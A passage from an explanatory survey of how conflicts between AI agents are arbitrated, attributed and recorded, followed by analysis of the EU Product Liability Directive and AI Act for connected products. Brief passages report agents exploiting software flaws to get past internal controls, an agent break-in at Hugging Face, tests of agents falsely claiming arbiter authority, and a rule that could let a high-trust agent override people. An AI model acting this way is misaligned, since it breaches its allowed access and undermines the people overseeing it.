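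He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, also rely on rules set beforehand, but they add a formula for ranking the agents. Agents submit proposals describing the result they want, and the software checks whether any two are incompatible. If so, it compares their priorities:

Priority = α × authority + β × trust

Authority comes from an agent's role, and trust is a score from 0 to 1 based on the agent's past performance. The operator chooses the weights α and β. Proposals that are too old cannot override recent ones, and a person decides exact ties. The winning agent receives a temporary credential that works only for the approved action on the approved machine.

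Suppose the restore needs fresh approval at 2:10, so its renewal competes with the isolation request.

| | Authority | Trust | Priority if α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Priority if α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agent | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Recovery agent | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.705 |

A small change in the weights reverses the decision, and neither score depends on what the thief could do in half an hour. The shop could add a rule about intruders, but He and Yu acknowledge that people must write such rules by hand, which takes foresight. If the restore did not need renewing, the isolation might fail whatever its priority, because OpenKedge lets only one of two incompatible actions produce recorded effects, and the restore would already have produced some.

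He and Yu simulated several conflicts. In one, a person proposed an "open" state while an agent proposed "closed", and the software followed the person. They do not report how many such cases they ran. They also submitted the same 10,000 proposals more than once and got identical decisions each time. Each check took 11 milliseconds on average. This is good evidence that the system is consistent, but badly chosen weights would produce the same bad decision every time.

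### Letting the agents talk

Both designs need someone with the authority to set rules for every agent. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) addresses cases where nobody has that authority, such as when a security company runs one agent and a hosting company runs the other.

Under MPAC, each agent announces what it plans to do and which resources it will use. A coordinating program detects that both plans involve the order server and reports a conflict. Each agent can then accept or dispute the other's plan and give reasons. Only a participant with the role of owner or arbiter may resolve the conflict. Once someone has escalated it, only an arbiter or the person or agent named in the escalation may resolve it, and the coordinator rejects a ruling from anyone else. To guard against stale authorisation, the coordinator also rejects any change based on an outdated version of the resource.

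If no ruling arrives in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resource. This works for a shared document, which stays the same while people argue, but a server under attack keeps changing. If the agents need approval before each change, the freeze prevents them from isolating the server or finishing the restore, so the server stays half restored and connected to the attacker.

Qian and colleagues wrote 223 tests for two versions of the software. Of these, 66 simulated attempts to get round the rules, for instance by claiming to be an arbiter. They also ran live demonstrations with agents based on the language model Claude. In one, two agents planned overlapping edits to a program, one to fix a security flaw and the other to remove duplicated code. When asked separately, both put the security fix first. In another, a third Claude agent acted as arbiter and settled a dispute. The demonstrations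 show that the messages work, but there were too few runs to show how often agents reach sound decisions.

The paper also reports that three agents reviewed a code change in 27 seconds with MPAC, compared with 132 seconds without it. Qian and colleagues stress that this was a single run. The agents without MPAC worked one at a time, so much of the gain may have come from working in parallel.

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which two agents controlled the same diesel generators and batteries on a simulated local grid. At an hour when grid power was expensive, the cost agent's goal favored running the generators and discharging the batteries, while the resilience agent's goal favored saving fuel and charging the batteries. Each agent bargained without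 revealing its aims, putting its offers in public messages and its reasoning in a separate private field.

The researchers compared three methods over 20 trials. The agents negotiated directly, worked through a mediator agent, or followed a fixed procedure that repeatedly averaged their demands and gave more weight to the more flexible one. Scores range from 0, the worst result for an agent, to 1, the best possible.

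| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening demands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference. Direct negotiation was the most efficient, but its results varied widely between trials. Poudel and colleagues report that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer. The average gap between the two agents does not show the gain in fairness, since it was 0.07 with direct negotiation, 0.07 with the fixed procedure and 0.12 with the mediator. But the researchers judged fairness from the individual trials, and results that favor opposite agents can cancel out in an average.

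The fixed procedure can reward exaggeration. Suppose one agent wants a generator to produce 60 kilowatts and the other wants 40. If the second agent opens with a demand for 20, the first average is 40. The second agent then accepts that average, which gives it unlimited weight and ends the process at the 40 kilowatts it wanted. The agents in the experiment had instructions to open with their true preference, but a rival company's agent might not.

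Negotiating agents might find the third option for the order server, keeping only the link to the backup store, even if no rule mentioned it. The experiment is weak evidence that they would, because its agents bargained over amounts of power and could settle on an amount in between. To compromise over the server, agents would have to think of a new option. Poudel and colleagues say their framework also supports non-numerical decisions, but they did not test any.

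Bargaining takes time as well. In the one trial the paper describes in detail for each method, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The fixed procedure had not produced an agreement after ten rounds, so its last weighted average became the result.

### Justifying the outcome afterwards

Besanson rejects letting agents negotiate conflicts in ordinary language because nobody could audit the resolution. This objection has considerable merit. If the shop asks why its server stayed connected, a rule-based arbiter can identify the rule and who wrote it, and would reach the same answer again from the same facts. Negotiating agents can produce a transcript, but the grid agents reached different results from the same starting conditions, so a transcript explains one outcome without showing that the next customer would get the same treatment. The real reason for a concession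 may also be in a private field that its owner won't disclose.

However, a rule that is easy to audit can still be wrong for a particular case. The fixed rule adopted after Überlingen works well partly because the conflict it covers takes few forms. Agents that devise their own actions can conflict in far more ways, and more of those conflicts will fall outside any list drawn up in advance. SARC sends unlisted conflicts to a person, who may already have other cases waiting.

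Combining the two methods looks more promising than using either alone, though none of the four papers tests the combination. The agents could negotiate freely, but their agreement would take effect only if it passed fixed checks. For example, the shop might accept any agreement that blocked outside traffic within two minutes. The agents could then find the third option themselves, and the record would show which check it had passed.

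An arbiter would not help much if the agents' approved repairs made things worse. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) argues that putting agents on call to deal with faults amounts to automating a control system. By Ashby's law, a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. The complexity that lets agents deal with many faults also makes their behaviour harder to predict. Hochstein cites security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past internal controls, so permissions may not contain an agent either.

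Hochstein predicts that agents will fix many incidents, then meet one they can't handle and make it worse before any person gets involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents were still trying to fix it. AWS's engineers faced a simpler version of this problem when they had to switch off automatic failover to stop it from removing working machines.

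One of OpenKedge's sample rules would partly address this. It stops an agent from changing a setting within an hour of a person changing it, unless the agent's trust score is at least 0.8. An agent that had fixed a hundred routine faults might well score higher than that, and the rule would then let it override people during the first incident it did not understand.

### Finding the agent at fault

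After a failure, somebody has to work out which agent caused it, and the logs may be too long to read by hand. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the responsible agent. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of agent teams failing to answer a question, often one that required searching the web or reading files.

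The task is to find the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

Results have improved since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that turns a log into a graph of which steps influenced which. The method found the exact step in 55.2% of cases and the right agent in 71.2%. The figure for agents can be higher because an agent may act many times in one log, so a method can choose the wrong step but the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

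These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because they cover only the logs from teams that a program assembled automatically. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), Who&When has 126 such logs and 58 from a team that engineers designed by hand. On those 58, the best method in 2025 found the exact step only 8.8% of the time. With raw logs, the score in the influence-graph study was 46.4%, so its graphs and search method added about nine percentage points.

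The method came within three steps of the error 84% of the time. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the automatically assembled teams produced shorter logs, as *StepFinder* (2026) points out. In a 14-step log, a seven-step window (the error and three steps either side) would cover half the log.

*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes fault-finding in single-agent logs as nearly saturated, so its main test leaves those logs out and uses a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made these by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed. This makes the correct answer much more certain than when experts judge old logs, but every failure has a single cause by design. A method could score 100% on such a benchmark and still be useless when a failure comes from a conflict between two sound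 decisions.

### When neither agent made a mistake

Suppose both agents on the order server act. The isolation interrupts the restore, and the shop loses a morning's sales. Each agent acted sensibly given the information it had. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires a decisive error to be a mistake, so under it this failure has none.

Investigators could drop that condition and ask which action, if left out, would have avoided the half-restored database, but both agents' actions would qualify. Under the rule of choosing the earliest, they would then blame the recovery agent simply because it started at 2:00, before the security agent acted. The definition also assumes that only one agent acts at each step, so it cannot represent overlapping actions.

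Other researchers have loosened the definition. *DCFA* (2026) covers failures that no single correction would repair, and selects the error whose correction would help most. *Aegis* (2025) labels each failure with a set of faulty agents and their errors. Both allow for shared fault but still look for errors. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to the server case because it accepts several valid explanations at once, even if they name different agents. Yet *CoLFA* (2026), published in November, again looks for one decisive step and one responsible agent.

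Even a list of several steps would miss the most useful explanation, which is that nobody had decided whether isolation or recovery should take precedence. People left this undecided when they set up the agents months earlier, and it is not a step in either agent's log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation" when attribution is weak.

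### What a decision record must contain

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on earlier research that divides accountability into three phases, in which someone gives information about their conduct, others question it, and those others reach a judgment. Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent may have to decide beforehand what information to keep. After a collision, the agent's own reasons are not enough, as in the bank example, where the two payroll logs held correct reasons but could not explain the unpaid wages.

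The table shows a fuller record for the order server. Here the shop has set isolation as the default if no operator replies within ten minutes.

| What to record | Entry for the isolation | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, for whom and with what authority | The security agent, for the security company, under its contract with the shop | Who must explain the action |
| What the agent saw, and when | Stolen password seen at 2:10; server status last read at 1:58 | The agent did not know about the restore |
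| Which rules the software checked | The rule on intruders applied; no rule covered restores | The precedence rule was missing |
| Other actions on the same target | Restore in progress, due to finish at 2:40 | Which other record to read |
| Who settled the conflict, and how | Operator asked at 2:10; no reply by 2:20; default applied | No person chose the outcome |
| State before and after | Connected and half restored; then isolated, restore failed | What the two actions did together |

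Together, the 2026 designs supply most of these fields. Besanson requires a record of the chain of people and agents behind each action, the authority they had, the constraints checked, and the state before and after. He and Yu link each proposal to its context, the policy decision and the result, and join the entries cryptographically so that later tampering is easier to detect. Qian and colleagues add markers showing what information each participant had when it acted, and record who settled a conflict and whether that was before or after escalation.

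The agents cannot fill in every field themselves. The security agent had no information about the restore, so the arbiter has to record the competing action and how the conflict ended. Without an arbiter, investigators would have to match two separate logs, which would require synchronized clocks and a shared identifier for the server.

Software can check some of this. Besanson's audit program compares each recorded action with the declared constraints, and it found no discrepancies in the 50 simulated runs. It would also find none in the table if the software had followed every rule the shop had written, so a person would still have to notice that no rule covered restores.

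The records are harder to assemble when the agents belong to different companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, warns that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. The evidence may also be beyond any one organisation's reach. The security company would hold one log and the hosting company the other, and each would have a reason to withhold whatever made it look responsible. The shop's contracts would have to require both companies to keep their records and hand them over after a failure.

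## The EU Product Liability Directive and connected products

A shop can write record-keeping duties into its contracts, but a homeowner whose safety devices conflict often has no contract with the manufacturers, and an injured visitor has none. EU countries must apply a new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), to such cases if the product was first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that the new law replaces.

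In its original text, the new directive applied to products marketed after 9 December, and the old one continued to apply only to products marketed before that date, so neither covered products marketed on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Each of the 27 member states must write the directive into national law. Until a state does so, an injured person generally can't rely on the new rules against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's tally from late summer, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress.

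Germany's parliament later passed the law, on 8 October, but Austria's still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. At least four countries are therefore ready, and others may have passed their drafts during the autumn.

### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must show that someone was careless. Under *strict liability*, she must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The maker can't avoid liability by proving that it took care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so one that meets its specification exactly can still be defective.

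The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the software's defects.

A product's ability to learn doesn't excuse its manufacturer either. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation. The executive in his example, who is stranded in an adaptive lift, would still get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover money lost through a missed meeting.

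### Two safety systems and one valve

In a hypothetical example, a house has a sprinkler system from one maker and a leak guard from another, and both control the same water valve. A fire starts in the kitchen, and the sprinkler system opens the valve. The leak guard detects a sudden heavy flow, treats it as a burst pipe and closes the valve. The two systems keep opening and closing the valve while the fire spreads upstairs.

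With a steady water supply, the fire would have done almost no damage. Instead, the homeowner loses €90,000, made up of €62,000 for repairs, €16,000 for belongings, and €12,000 for medical treatment and the wages she lost while injured. The directive covers all these losses.

She can prove the damage with bills. To prove a defect, she can point to two factors that a court must consider. One is how other products that people can be expected to use with the product could foreseeably affect it. The preamble gives a smart home as an example. The other is whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. If she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, the court presumes the defect.

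The factor about other products covers only how they affect the product alleged to be defective, so it fits a claim about the sprinkler system, which lost its water, better than one about the leak guard, which cut the water off. Against the leak guard's maker, she would do better to rely on the general test and argue that people expect a leak detector not to stop the water during a fire. The court may consider this argument because it must take all the circumstances into account.

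The makers hold most of the technical evidence. If a claim is plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. The Spanish government's committee on the blackout had no comparable power and relied on voluntary cooperation.

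The directive sets no rules on disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. This gives the homeowner a reason to sue both makers, because she would need both devices' logs to show why the valve kept moving. If she sued only the sprinkler maker, national law would determine whether she could get the leak guard's log.

She may still struggle to explain the failure, especially if the leak guard had learned what normal flow looks like. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The court must then presume what she has shown to be likely, and the maker can try to rebut it. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals require a lower degree of difficulty, which may conflict with the directive.

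### Whom she can sue

The homeowner can sue either maker or both. If a maker is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue a company that stores and ships the product. The shop that sold the device is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

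One maker may also be liable for the other's device if it made or approved the connection, for example by selling the leak guard as part of its sprinkler system. The leak guard is then a *component*, and the sprinkler maker is liable for its defects alongside the company that made it. The leak guard's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the whole system or from the sprinkler maker's instructions.

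According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands. The parties could therefore dispute whether a "works with" badge on the box amounts to consent. If the homeowner connected the two devices herself through a common standard, each manufacturer would probably be liable only for its own product.

### Dividing the bill

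If both products are defective, the makers are *jointly and severally liable*. The homeowner can collect the full €90,000 from either maker, but only once, and the maker that pays can seek a contribution from the other. National law determines each maker's share. The results in the table hold only if no other law changes them.

| Finding | Sprinkler maker bears | Leak-guard maker bears | Homeowner receives |
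|---|---|---|---|
| Both defective, equal shares | €45,000 | €45,000 | €90,000 |
| Both defective, leak guard two-thirds responsible | €30,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 |
| Both defective, leak-guard maker bankrupt | €90,000 | €0 | €90,000 |
| Only the sprinkler system defective | €90,000 | €0 | €90,000 |
| Neither defective | €0 | €0 | €0 |

In the third row, the risk of one maker's bankruptcy falls on the other maker instead of the homeowner. The fourth row reflects a rule that a liable company can't reduce what it owes an injured person because someone else's conduct also contributed to the harm.

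Her own negligence can reduce the award. If she had ignored an update that would have fixed the conflict, a court might cut the award by a fifth, to €72,000. A maker can't use its terms of sale to limit what it owes her, and national law can't cap it.

The directive's exception for small software firms affects only how companies divide the compensation between them. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek a contribution from that firm, but the injured person can still claim the full amount from either company.

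### If each product works properly alone

The claim can succeed even if the sprinklers put out every test fire and the leak guard stops every test leak, because the court judges each product in the setting where people can be expected to use it. Both devices work on a home's water supply, so each maker should have expected some homes to have the two together.

The court must still find at least one of the products defective, because the directive has no category for a defective combination. But unlike Zhang and colleagues' test for AI agents, the directive does not require finding a step where somebody made a mistake. A missing precedence rule for the valve could be the defect.

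The claim is much weaker if the combination was unusual. Suppose the homeowner had written her own program that let the leak guard control a valve reserved for the sprinklers, and neither maker could have expected this. Probably neither product would be defective, and she would get nothing under the directive. Joint and several liability would not help her, because it applies only to companies that are already liable.

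A maker that can still send updates keeps control of its product, so a court can judge the product's safety as of the time that control ends. If the leak guard came onto the market two years after the sprinkler system, the sprinkler maker could say that it had no way to anticipate the conflict. But once it had heard of similar fires, it would find it hard to defend leaving the conflict in place.

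The directive doesn't require makers to supply updates, but a maker that could have supplied a necessary safety update can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold. That argument also fails if an update created the conflict, for instance by lowering the flow at which the leak guard closes the valve. Another company that substantially modifies a device and puts it back on the market is liable as its manufacturer, except for defects in parts the modification did not affect.

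Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product. This defence would be weak here, because an engineer could have found the conflict by connecting the two devices and starting a test fire. It would be stronger for a fault that appears only when seven particular devices out of ten are active. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence, according to Reed Smith.

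A maker is also not liable if the defect resulted from complying with the law. If fire regulations required the sprinkler system to open the valve and plumbing regulations required the leak guard to close it, both makers might avoid liability, and the homeowner could be left with nothing. The directive lets countries compensate victims through special funds in such cases but does not oblige them to.

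She could also lose if the evidence implicates both makers equally. Suppose it shows that exactly one device was defective but not which one, so the probability is 50% for each. If the court takes "likely" to mean more than 50%, she fails against both makers, even though one of them owes her money. The directive does not define "likely" or provide a rule for this situation, although some national laws have such a rule.

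Courts have not yet settled these questions under the new rules, because the first products they cover go on sale on 9 December.

### Losses the directive does not cover

Only people, not companies, can claim for their losses. The directive excludes property used exclusively for business and any data used for business, even if the data also has a personal use. If the homeowner used her burned laptop for both work and family photos, she could claim for the laptop and the photos but not for her clients' files. If she used it only for work, she could not claim for the laptop either.

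The directive also excludes *pure economic loss*, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property. The unpaid wages in the bank example, the sales that AWS customers lost and the losses of investors who sold at collapsed prices are all pure economic losses. Privacy violations and discrimination alone do not support a claim.

The deaths at Überlingen and in Tempe are the kind of harm the directive covers. Uber was not selling its test car, but the directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use. Liability can begin when the company first uses the product commercially. Under these rules, Uber could probably have been liable for the Tempe crash without proof of carelessness. It might have argued that a test was not commercial use, or that Herzberg's own negligence should reduce the award.

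For other losses, people and companies must rely on national fault law or a contract. If the homeowner's work-only laptop burned and she lost a client as a result, she could sue the leak guard's maker for negligence. She would need evidence of carelessness, such as earlier complaints the maker had ignored. Many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the shop that lost a morning's sales would have a harder case.

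The shop could bring claims under its contracts, but the directive's ban on limiting liability applies only to claims under the directive. If national law allows it, a supplier can still offer a business customer little more than service credits. Contract law is more useful to the homeowner for replacing the devices, since product liability does not cover the defective product itself. She can ask the seller to repair or replace them.

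### The contrast with US law

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Most states have some form of strict liability, but many require a person injured by a faulty design to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. The homeowner could propose a valve that gives the sprinklers priority. US law is less settled than EU law on whether software is a product, although in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed.

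Evidence is usually easier to obtain in the US, because parties can demand documents before trial, including from companies outside the lawsuit. Collecting full damages can be harder, since many states have limited joint and several liability. In Arizona, where the Uber crash happened, each defendant generally pays only its own share. The homeowner could collect only half her loss in Arizona if the two makers were equally responsible and one was bankrupt.

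### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems before they cause harm, but it doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. It can help them indirectly, because under the directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

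| Who | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| The *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Manage risks, build in human oversight and automatic logging, give instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| The *deployer*, which uses the system in its work | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
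| Anyone who substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk | Take over the provider's duties |

Providers must also make these systems as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people or other systems. If a provider uses another company's AI component, the two companies generally need a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider requires. When a third party takes over the provider's duties, the original provider must cooperate with that party.

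None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) delayed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Commission gives lifts and toys as examples of such products.

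The delay in the AI Act's logging requirement weakens the new liability rules. The directive's preamble says courts should presume a defect if a product lacks legally required logging. But the AI Act will not require logs from AI built into products until almost 20 months after the directive takes effect, so until then a claimant will have to find the requirement in another law.

Even after August 2028, many connected devices will fall outside the high-risk rules. AI in a product is generally high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component by the purpose its provider intends, and excludes AI meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance.

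But a convenience system can disable a safety system. If an AI program closed the water valve at night to save water, it could stop the sprinklers without being a safety component. The Act might then require a log from the sprinkler system but not from the program that cut off its water. If the leak guard followed a fixed limit set by an engineer, it would probably not count as AI.

According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendment moves AI in machinery out of the full high-risk regime and requires the European Commission to add the corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

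### The dispute over AI liability

Businesses object that disclosure could expose trade secrets, that presumptions could make them pay for harm their products did not cause, and that legal and insurance costs will deter small developers. Consumer advocates reply that the maker has the design documents and logs, while the injured person sees only the result. *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, from the European consumer group BEUC, presents the revised directive as one of the group's successes.

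Connected products make the businesses' objections more serious, because no maker can test its device with every other device on the market. The directive partly addresses this by counting only foreseeable effects. But a maker with a small share of responsibility may also have to pay a bankrupt company's share. That seems harsh, but the maker can insure itself or vet the companies it works with, and the homeowner usually can't do either.

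A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

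The proposal covered any victim and any type of damage that national law compensates, so the shop could have used it to claim for lost sales if national law allowed that. The proposal would not have helped when two systems conflicted and nobody had been careless.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament sought to revive the idea by calling for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

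The AI Act regulates companies' conduct and leaves compensation to other laws. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A company in that position could not claim for its own losses under the new Product Liability Directive, even if it proved that the software was defective.
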